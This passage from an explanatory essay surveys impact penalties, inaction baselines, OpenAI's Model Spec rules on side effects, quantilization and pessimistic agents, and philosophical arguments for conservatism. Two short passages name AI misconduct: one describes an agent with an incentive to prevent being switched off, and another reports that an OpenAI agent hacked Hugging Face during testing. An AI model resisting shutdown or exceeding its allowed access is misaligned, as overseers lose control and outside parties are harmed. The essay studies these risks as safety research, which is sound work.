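rollout value = (1 − γ) × [V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …]

V₀ is the value of the state now, V₁ its value after one step of doing nothing, and so on. Suppose the value is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken, with γ = 0.99. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the rollout value is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, V₀ and V₁ are 1 and all later values are 0, so the rollout value is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99), or about 0.02. The agent therefore receives a penalty of about 0.98 when it acts, before the vase breaks. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at only one later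 time step, which is simpler but misses any effect after that step.

The stepwise baseline can fail even with rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues' later paper describes an agent that has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent receives a penalty. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. If the penalty also counted gains, the agent would even be penalized for closing the door.

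For this reason, the later paper recommends going back to measuring from the start of the episode. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The table shows the agent's incentives under each baseline, using discounted relative reachability that counts only losses. The last column comes from reasoning about the example, not from an experiment.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open front door |
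|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the food | Keeps the vase safe | Closes it |
| Inaction | Leaves the food | Puts the vase back | Closes it |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Leaves the food | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves it open |

None of the three gets every case right. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an earlier action, but the purpose of the task distinguishes them. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, but it took the vase off the belt to save it.

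Krakovna and colleagues suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward. The designer could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is safe, so that putting it back would lose points. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the harm its finished work causes. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning points after it has finished has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

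Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could reverse effects other than those that follow from reaching the goal. In the vase example, the vase survives because the agent takes it off the belt, so the agent would have to leave it intact. In the shopping example, the door is opened before the goal is reached, so the agent could close it. The proposal requires an accurate graph and a task with a definite goal, and they leave open how to extend it to other tasks.

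### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines also depend on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing for a moment, the car crashes. A stepwise penalty compares every action with that crash, so it doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee that would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Starting from the beginning of the journey doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent might take over a moving car from a human driver, in which case doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. Armstrong and Levinstein's definition seems to handle this case better, because its baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on and the human would presumably have kept driving.

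The definition of the status quo also matters when a machine replaces someone. Suppose a hospital installs a monitoring robot and sends the night nurse home. If the baseline is a robot that stands still, it includes a patient deteriorating unnoticed. If the baseline is a hospital that never bought the robot, the nurse would have noticed, so the robot's failure to do so counts as a change for the worse. The second baseline is clearly better, but it requires predicting what people would have done, which gets harder the longer the machine has been doing their job.

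Rollouts have a similar problem because they assume the agent freezes after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare to land, so the penalty reflects a fall the agent would have avoided. They suggest simulating what the agent plans to do next. This might also solve the door problem, because an agent that planned to close the door would avoid the penalty for opening it.

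Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the car's baseline could be to follow the road, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to a particular task. In a later paper, they use the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, but Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the agent. An expert could write such a policy for a car, although this takes time and isn't always feasible. The expert would also have to decide what counts as harm, and could forget something just as the designer of the original reward did.

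### Small causes and chance events

Even where a machine can safely stand still, its ordinary movements may change a great deal. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny disturbance can eventually lead to a very different outcome. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a strong penalty for changing things will then stop the machine from acting at all, while a weak one may allow real damage along with harmless changes. This problem is much more serious if everyday actions such as walking across a room have such effects than if only unusual ones, such as firing a weapon, do.

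A more capable agent may have more trouble with this, because it can predict more of each step's consequences. Limiting its predictions would be a poor solution, since the agent also needs them to avoid side effects. Describing the world more coarsely helps somewhat. For example, a machine that forecasts online sales can work with total demand instead of modelling every customer. But a small disturbance can still grow until it affects the coarse description.

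When chance affects what happens, the agent's world could be compared with one particular alternative or with a range of them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to let the person knock it over in those cases and to leave the vase alone in the other 90%. If the baseline were an average of all possible outcomes, the vase would count as 90% intact, and the agent would have a reason to step in when the person was about to knock it over. They therefore suggest comparing each outcome with what would have happened by default under the same chance events. A simulation can replay those events exactly, but it isn't clear how anyone could do this in the real world.

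Lindner and colleagues prefer Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions. In the vase example, an agent that does nothing leaves the probability of breakage at 10% and receives no penalty. An agent that smashes the vase raises the probability to 100% and is penalised for the difference. This avoids penalising the agent for random variation, though in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put it into practice. It can also miss damage that the agent causes. Suppose the agent always saves the vase from the clumsy visitor, but breaks it on one in nine of the other occasions. The overall probability of breakage is still 10%, so the agent receives no penalty.

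### Harms that the machine allows

In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but they say that "the agent does not cause these outcomes", so the outcomes are not side effects. This relies on a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many people think that pushing a stranger into a river is worse than walking past a stranger who is drowning, even if the stranger dies in both cases.

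An inaction penalty draws this line more sharply than most people would. They may think walking past is less bad than pushing, but few think it doesn't matter. In the earlier example of a house on fire, a robot that stands by has an impact of zero. If it puts the fire out, a penalty that counts only losses is still zero. But if the fire would have destroyed 90% of what the robot could later do in the house, saving the house incurs 0.9β under a penalty that counts all changes. In a more optimistic example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, and an impact penalty discourages it from doing so.

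One argument for the distinction is that it leaves people in charge of their own lives. If everyone had to prevent every harm they could, they would constantly interfere with others, often based on a mistaken view of what was good for them. The argument is particularly strong for a machine with an incomplete list of values. The agent in the sushi restaurant took a hungry person's dinner to prevent what its penalty counted as a loss. A machine responsible only for its own effects has fewer chances to make such mistakes.

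One argument against the distinction between doing and allowing harm compares two cases that are otherwise alike. Suppose two lodgers each want their landlord dead. One unplugs the carbon monoxide alarm in the landlord's bedroom on a night when the boiler is leaking. The other goes to do the same, finds the alarm already unplugged and leaves it that way. Both know what will happen, and both could easily prevent it. The second lodger seems no better than the first, which suggests that the difference between doing and allowing doesn't matter in itself. Defenders of the distinction can reply that the lodgers' shared malice hides a difference that would show up in other cases, but they still have to explain what that difference is.

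Even people who accept the distinction between causing harm and allowing it usually make exceptions for anyone who has taken on a responsibility. A driver who lets go of the steering wheel can't say that she merely allowed the crash, and a lifeguard can't treat a drowning swimmer the way a passer-by might. A stepwise baseline doesn't allow for these exceptions, because it compares only the latest action with doing nothing, regardless of how the agent came to be in control. It also gives the agent no reason to end a harm that continues by default, however serious.

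### What is the default for a language model?

A language model has no obvious equivalent of the no-op available to a grid-world agent. If someone asks how to treat a burn, refusing to answer is also a response with consequences. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, listed examples of side effects that included sending emails, deleting files, giving a program more access to a system, and using up a user's time and money, which even generating text may do.

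The document's baseline was mainly what the user had agreed to. Before a complicated task, the model and the user were to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covered what the model could do, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop and ask. Within that scope, the model was to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and avoid bad surprises, meaning lasting harm that the user might not have intended to permit. Suppose a user asks a model to book a £400 flight, and it also signs them up for a £5 subscription. Compared with doing nothing, the flight changes the user's bank balance far more, but only the subscription falls outside the agreement.

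An agreement with the user separates intended from unintended effects better than any of the three baselines, because the user can explain what the task is for. It still depends on what the user has thought of. OpenAI told models to favour approaches that disrupt users and other people as little as possible. This gives some protection to people who have no part in the agreement, though the model has to work out for itself what would disrupt them.

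OpenAI wanted the model to favor reversible actions where the agreement was unclear. In one example, a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails. The model was to suggest archiving them instead of deleting them, so that the user could recover any that mattered. If doubts remained, the model was to make assumptions acceptable across the plausible interpretations. This resembles the risk-averse planning in inverse reward design, but with a few interpretations of a request instead of a sample of reward functions.

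OpenAI also addressed a problem similar to that of the car on the winding road. A model that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started or had finished. The document told models to prepare for a sudden shutdown before taking irreversible steps, such as by making a backup, testing the plan in a dry run and writing down how to reverse it. These preparations make later inaction safer, which a stepwise penalty doesn't do.

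The 2025 document also distinguished firmly between doing and allowing. It barred models from enforcing law or morality, and from stepping outside the agreed scope even when that seemed to be in the user's best interest. A model could advise someone about a conflict with a colleague, but it could never message the colleague on its own initiative. If two of the document's highest-level rules conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. These rules limit the damage a model with mistaken values can do, but they also require a model to hold back when its judgement is right.

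At that time, OpenAI placed the rule about side effects at the highest level, "root", which users and developers couldn't override. The company published a new version on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. Under the 2025 rules, users and developers could explicitly override a user-level default. If that is still true, a user can now authorise more disruptive behaviour than before. That makes sense when the files belong to the user. When the side effects fall on someone else, more of the protection has to come from other parts of the document, such as harm minimisation, one of the new version's five values.

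OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. This moves away from the original hope behind impact penalties, that a machine could avoid damage without understanding what people value. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also criticises many of its new examples because several considerations already settle the answers, so the examples don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

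A written default also has to influence what the model does. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. CNA also notes that the update followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The 2025 version had already instructed models to treat side effects as real, even in what looked like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

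## When is caution mathematically guaranteed to help?

Experiments with penalties and baselines show how particular agents behaved in particular worlds, but a proof can cover untested worlds that meet its assumptions. Researchers have proved guarantees for agents that leave everything outside their objective unchanged, for agents that choose among familiar actions, and for agents that plan for the worst and can hand control to someone they trust.

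### What a partial list of values does to the rest

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, and a person prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources keep them from all increasing together. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

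If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an online content recommender. Its designer values the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table uses invented starting levels of 2, 2, 6 and 6, and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

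| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Proxy maximised, others held at 6 | 3.7 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy pushed further | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The start uses only 80 of the available 100, so the robot can at first raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being. If it then reduces those two equally, the total peaks at 20, falls back to 16 and ends at 14.1. A designer who checked only the early results would think the proxy was working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own simulation, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

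In this example the designer loses only 1.9 points overall. The total can fall without limit only if the unmentioned attributes can fall very far. In addition, for any level of value u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u must form a compact set, which here means roughly that they don't stretch out to infinity, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

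The proof starts with the set of possible states worth at least u. Because this set is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot could still lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the set, and a robot that keeps improving the proxy will eventually leave it. This is true for every u, so no level of value is safe if the omitted attributes can fall low enough.

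Suppose two attributes, x and y, cannot sum to more than 0, and the total value is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each unit lost from an attribute doubles the harm from that attribute. At x = y = 0, the total is −2. If the robot raises x to 10 by lowering y to −10, the total is about −1,024, and at 20 and −20 it is below −1 million. But if the total value were x + y, each gain would cancel the matching loss, and the total would stay at 0 however far the robot went. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns, or on each further gain requiring a larger sacrifice elsewhere. These conditions are common but not universal.

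### Keeping everything else the same

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. They assume that the proxy gives the correct value of the mentioned attributes while the others stay where they are:

proxy(mentioned) = true value(mentioned, others at their starting levels)

This follows because the robot visits only states in which the others are at their starting levels. In those states the proxy equals the true value, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the example, the robot reaches 19.5 instead of 14.1.

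That result is close to the best possible because the unmentioned attributes happened to start at high levels. If the starting levels had been 6, 6, 2 and 2, also worth 16, the same restriction would have led to only 17.6. An attribute already at its minimum stays there. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the designer misjudges the attributes the proxy does mention.

The designer can do better by changing the proxy at regular intervals. In the example, raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of the limited resource, while raising one from 6 to 7 uses 13, so the robot should work on the low ones first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best state if each new proxy covers the attributes where resources currently do the most and the least good, and the robot holds the rest fixed. But the designer has to know the level of every attribute and what it is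 worth, so this doesn't help with a value nobody has noticed.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can also respond to every attribute and still be wrong because it is simpler than the real values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that the earlier model leaves out such proxies. The paper gives a condition under which these proxies can be catastrophic too, meaning that the expected true value falls to the worst level available as optimisation grows stronger.

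They also show how small the error can be. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a single error like this is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an agent could be right about 1,023 of them and still cause a crash. (The theorem shows that such an agent could pass a test of its overall accuracy, not that training is likely to produce one.)

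The harm from the error depends on how hard the agent optimises. One of Cross and colleagues' models multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(k × the agent's value for it), so a larger k means stronger optimisation. If the four settings start out equally likely, their average value to people is 0.5. It falls to about 0.26 at k = 10 and to almost 0 at k = 100. They conclude that designers should limit how hard an agent optimises instead of relying only on training before deployment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting an agent's abilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

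### Choosing among familiar actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a way of limiting optimisation called quantilization, described in *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked. The designer starts with a distribution of familiar actions, such as those people would take, weighted by how often they would take them. The agent ranks these actions by its own objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original frequencies.

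Such an agent, called a quantilizer, can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the familiar distribution. If D(a) is the familiar probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost of the action that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

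The proof assumes nothing about c except that it is never negative, so the bound holds even for a cost that nobody has described or measured.

Suppose one in a thousand of the plans human traders come up with would do £2,000 of damage to bystanders, and the rest would do none. In the worst case, the harmful plans are also the most profitable. The table shows what different agents would do in this case.

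| Agent | Chance of a harmful plan | Expected damage per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the traders | 0.1% | £2 |
| Picks from the top 10% | 1% | £20 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 10% | £200 |
| Always picks the most profitable plan | 100% | £2,000 |

A smaller q increases profit but weakens the guarantee. Taylor proved that no other strategy does better on the agent's objective without risking a larger increase in cost.

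The bound ensures safety only if harmful choices are rare enough in the familiar distribution. If railway staff choose the crash setting once in 100,000 decisions, an agent that picks from their top 10% chooses it at most once in 10,000. But if the designer treats all four settings as equally familiar, the crash setting starts with a probability of 25%. If the agent mistakenly ranks that setting first and picks from the top half, it chooses the crash 50% of the time, which is double the starting probability and the most the bound allows.

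*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer can do harm even when people's usual behaviour looks harmless on average, because good unmeasured effects can cancel out bad ones in the average. Suppose half of people's usual plans would help the neighbours by 1,000 points and half would harm them by 1,000. The average effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only harmful plans. Carey proves that if there is no limit to how good or bad the unmeasured effects can be, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

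Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a simulated body was meant to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so an agent trained on that reward leaned and fell over. The quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks, but one of them clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task. In the other two, a car game and a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, so the experiments are weak evidence that the theory explains when the method works. The quantilizers also had to estimate the familiar distribution from a limited number of demonstrations, which adds error that the theorem doesn't cover.

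MIRI acknowledges a further problem with repeated decisions. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, it can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of actions by up to 10¹⁰. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but requires a distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions under an assumption about the independence of costs, and gives an algorithm that is about as easy to run as ordinary optimisation.

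### Respecting precedent

A quantilizer needs someone to supply the familiar actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that learns how the world works as it acts and can ask a mentor to act in its place. The mentor could be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent starts with a long list of possible models of the world and revises their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β. It then plans for the worst case among these models, whereas inverse reward design plans for the worst case among reward functions. The agent calls on the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent, or if every plan might yield no reward.

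Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic enough agent probably won't be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. Their proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs, then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, the agent's observations fit this model and the real world equally well, so they never make the model less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds something better to do or calls on the mentor.

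Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or label it as bad. The theorem does assume that the list includes the true model of the world, that the rewards the agent really receives are always above zero, and that a program with limited time and memory could tell from the agent's history whether the event had occurred. Then

P(the agent ever causes the event first) ≤ (1 − β) / (the twin's initial probability)

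Suppose the agent initially gives the twin a probability of one in 100,000. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. At β = 0.95, the formula gives an upper limit of 5,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Events that take longer to describe tend to have less probable twins and so need even more pessimism. A designer who can't name the event can't calculate its twin's probability, so they have to guess how high to set β.

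The agent becomes cautious about pleasant surprises for the same reason. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run it still earns at least as much as the mentor would and almost never needs to ask for help. It can also earn more than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much, so the agent learns to choose heads more often.

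The same example shows a gap in the protection. Suppose the event is that an observer becomes 99% sure the choices aren't those of a fair coin. With the mentor in charge, this would probably never happen, but with the agent it is certain to happen, however high β is. A pessimistic enough agent probably won't take the step that first causes the event, so the mentor probably will. The theorem only covers who takes the last step, so it doesn't stop the agent from creating a situation in which the mentor's ordinary behaviour has a new result.

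The agent is also an idealisation. Nobody can carry out its calculations unless the list of models is very simple.

### Later versions, with and without a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar caution with a simpler design. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing they could be as low as −L, where L is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

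Suppose L is 100, a familiar plan is worth 0.8, and a new plan would be worth 1 if it went well. The agent rejects the new plan if it estimates more than about a 0.2% chance of ending up at −100. If even its best plan is worth −1 or less, the agent lets a mentor act. To learn, it also lets the mentor act at random steps, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning will not trigger any simple event before a mentor has triggered it. Unlike the 2020 limit, their limit on the risk doesn't depend on how complicated the world is. They also show that, ignoring constants, the agent does noticeably worse than the best of several mentors on roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps, or about 10,000 of the first million. The agent is still based on an ideal form of reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly.

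Mentors can be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can choose not to act. It starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and is unpredictable elsewhere, and it learns only where it can be sure that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. If the inputs keep coming from the same fixed distribution, its average shortfall shrinks towards zero. But Plaut proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help, so an agent without a mentor still needs something trustworthy to start from.

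### Holding fixed what the agent can't perceive

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A robot that can't perceive community well-being can't check whether it is still at 6. It could hold a stand-in fixed, such as the number of complaints, but well-being may change even when the stand-in doesn't.

The assumption that the measurements track the real levels is especially likely to fail under optimisation. Suppose the robot keeps the measurements for diversity and well-being at 6 while the real levels fall. Each fall frees resources for revenue and engagement, so the robot scores higher whenever it can lower the real levels without changing the measurements. Once the real levels reach 1, the designer is back to a total of 16 and has gained nothing from the restriction.

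Quantilization and pessimism restrict what the agent does instead of monitoring what happens, so they can offer some protection even for features that leave no trace. Suppose human assistants betray a confidence in one conversation out of 10,000, and nothing the machine records would reveal it. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of what those assistants might say will betray a confidence in at most one conversation out of 1,000.

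The pessimistic agent has a record of its own actions, even if it can't observe their effects. Suppose opening a certain valve would poison a river that nobody tests. Opening it would still appear in the agent's record, so if nobody has ever opened the valve, a pessimistic enough agent will probably leave it closed. But if the agent empties a bucket into the same drain every day and someone reroutes the drain into the river, its pessimism gives it no reason to stop, because the action is familiar and the agent observes nothing new. Neither approach holds the river's condition fixed. Each works only to the extent that familiar actions have acceptable effects.

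### No worse than what?

Suppose a factory already releases waste into a river every night, and a designer forgets to mention the river. A robot that keeps unmentioned attributes at their starting levels keeps the river polluted. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of the managers' usual plans may cause up to 100 times as much expected pollution as those plans do. The pessimistic agent has a precedent for releasing waste, so its theorem doesn't protect against its doing so again. Each agent can still satisfy its guarantee, because the guarantees compare its effects with the starting state, the usual plans or past events, and the proofs don't require these to be acceptable.

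The definition of a catastrophe may depend on present conditions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* sets the threshold for catastrophe no higher than "contemporary value", the best expected result of a policy chosen without knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. For an energy company, this is roughly the value of running the grid as its staff run it today. If the grid already has a serious hidden fault, an agent that leaves the grid as it is has not caused a catastrophe by this definition.

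*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explicitly compares an agent that learns from a mentor with the mentor itself, and the agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. Meeting this standard can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. A mentor with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand steps, and an agent that does nearly as well meets the standard.

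## Do the moral arguments for keeping things as they are support the bet?

A guarantee that a machine will do no worse than the present is useful only if the present is worth preserving. Philosophers and economists were debating when to preserve the status quo long before anyone designed an impact penalty. Some appeal to the wisdom built into old arrangements, others to the risks of change, the value of particular things, or the chance to learn more before acting. These arguments were made about human decisions. Some support the bet's goodness assumption about the present state of the world, and others support its asymmetry between losses and missed improvements. None gives much support to the tracking assumption, which links the changes a machine can measure to those it can't.

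### Purposes nobody can state

Edmund Burke, the politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, thought that each person's stock of reason was small and that people did better to draw on the reason nations had built up over ages. In 1929 the essayist G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton thought the reformer might be allowed to do so only after finding out why somebody had put it there.

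This supports the goodness assumption where it matters most for a machine, because an old arrangement may serve a purpose that nobody could put on a list of features. Suppose a village custom has lasted 50 years, and that each year the villagers had a 99% chance of keeping it if it did them good and a 90% chance if it did them harm. A good custom then has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, and a harmful one about 0.5%. A newcomer who started at even odds should be about 99% confident that the custom does good, even without knowing its purpose.

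But survival is evidence that a custom is harmless only if the villagers notice harm and can stop it. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain, master sweeps sent small boys up chimneys. The practice suited the sweeps and the householders, and the boys had no say. A custom that harms only people without a say may be just as likely to last as a harmless one, in which case the newcomer's odds are still even after 50 years of survival. Survival can even be evidence of harm. Suppose the harmful version is cheaper for the people in charge, so they have a 99% chance of keeping it each year, compared with 97% for a harmless version. Starting from even odds, there is then about a 74% chance that a custom that has lasted 50 years is harmful.

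In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) examine a biological version of the argument, which holds that the ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to ideal because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. They think this argument may well work for hearts, but only under several conditions. The trait must do the same job, with the same trade-offs, as it did for early humans. Evolution must have had time to find the best value. And what helped people reproduce must also help them live well. A taste for sugar fails the first condition, because it was useful when food was scarce but is harmful when sweets are always within reach. Cruelty may fail the last, since it could have helped people leave descendants while making life much worse. The same conditions apply to institutions, which may last because they are profitable or hard to challenge.

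A machine has further trouble using this argument, which treats a custom's age as evidence for keeping it. An impact penalty protects a new filing system just as firmly as one that has worked for a century. Chesterton's rule also allows a reformer to remove the fence once he understands its purpose, but a machine with no feature for that purpose can never come to understand it by itself.

### Why caution suits the well off

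*Order and the Reason to be Conservative* (Bushnell, 2022) says that recent philosophical work on conservatism has concentrated on whether a bias towards the status quo can be justified. *Analytic Conservatism* (Brennan and Hamlin, 2004) treats this bias as a key part of the conservative disposition and asks when it would be good for many people to have it. Its case relies on diminishing returns. Each further improvement adds less value than the one before, so someone who only wants the highest average value will turn down many gambles, as if they disliked risk.

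Suppose x measures how well off someone is, 0 is the lowest possible level, and the value of being at x is √x. A proposed change would leave the person at either 0 or 8, with equal probability.

| Starting level | Value of staying | Average value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

For someone at 4, the change leaves the average level the same but lowers the average value from 2 to 1.41, so it would need about a 71% chance of success to be worth trying. The same gamble can only help someone at 0, who has nothing to lose, and it breaks even for someone at 2. Diminishing returns therefore support the asymmetry assumption only for people who are already fairly well off, so this argument can't make up for a failure of the goodness assumption.

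A limit on how bad failure can be has a similar effect. Taylor (2013), in *Analytic radicalism*, argues that Brennan and Hamlin's conclusion reverses if people can leave a jurisdiction that gets worse. In the example, suppose residents at 4 could move to a neighbouring town where they would be at 3. A failed reform would then leave them at 3 instead of 0, and the average value after the reform would be 2.28, which is better than keeping the status quo. Taylor concludes that a disposition towards radical reform is justified under some circumstances. Brooks (2015), in *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism*, re-examined both arguments and identified assumptions that this literature had left implicit.

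The example itself assumes that only one person is affected. Suppose the change would give each of ten people the same even chance of 0 or 8. If all ten start at 4, staying is worth 20 in total and the change about 14.1, so staying is better. If seven start at 4 and three at 0, staying is worth only 14, so the change is slightly better. But a learner that leaves out the three at 0 compares 14 with 9.9 and concludes that staying is clearly better, which is true for the seven people it counts but not for all ten.

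### Things that have no substitute

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. His reason, which has nothing to do with risk, is that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is or because of its relation to them. In both cases, they value it for more than the amount of value it contains.

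*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with an invented story about Michelangelo. He has carved his David from a unique material and realises that he could make an even more beautiful Eve from it, but only by destroying David. On Cohen's view he should leave David alone, although everyone agrees that Eve would be better.

The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes Cohen's paper, writes the condition for replacing an existing thing x with a new thing y as

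y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y stand for the intrinsic values of the two things, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets for already existing. If David is worth 10 and the extra weight is 3, an Eve worth 14 justifies the swap but an Eve worth 12 doesn't. Pugh and colleagues explain that Cohen thought people should regret what they had lost even when the swap is justified.

This asymmetry is strong, because an equally good replacement doesn't make up for a loss, but it applies only to valuable things. Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's view in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, but also points out that in cases of injustice or harm the status quo preserves things with negative value. Cohen's argument gives no reason to keep a cruel law just because a country already has it.

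Bader asks whether we should have the opposite bias about existing bad things, in favour of getting rid of them, and shows that this could absurdly lead us to keep making things worse. Suppose something has a value of −10, and the bias makes it count as −13. Replacing it with something worth −12 then looks like an improvement. Once the replacement exists, it counts as −15, so something worth −14 looks better. After five such replacements, the value has fallen from −10 to −20. The sensible response is to judge bad things without a bias in either direction. We then have good reason to replace them with anything better, unless the harm or expense of the change outweighs the improvement.

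Philosophers also disagree about why people want to save David. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a kind of value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's own cases don't favour his view over more ordinary ones, though a new case involving mirrored histories does. Pugh and colleagues suspect that history matters more than existence. If Michelangelo had only just finished Eve and wanted to reuse its material for something better, the case for letting him would be much stronger than it would be for David, even though both works exist.

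Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that the reason to keep things as they are comes from people's attachments, which are painful to break. On this view, what gets protected depends on whose attachments count, and people can also become attached to arrangements that harm them. Nebel discusses the economist Amartya Sen's examples of a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife, who may adapt their wishes to what they can get. He argues that it would be irrational for the housewife to prefer her domination, because the domination gives her reasons to object to it. A machine that inferred her interests from the household she maintains would miss those reasons.

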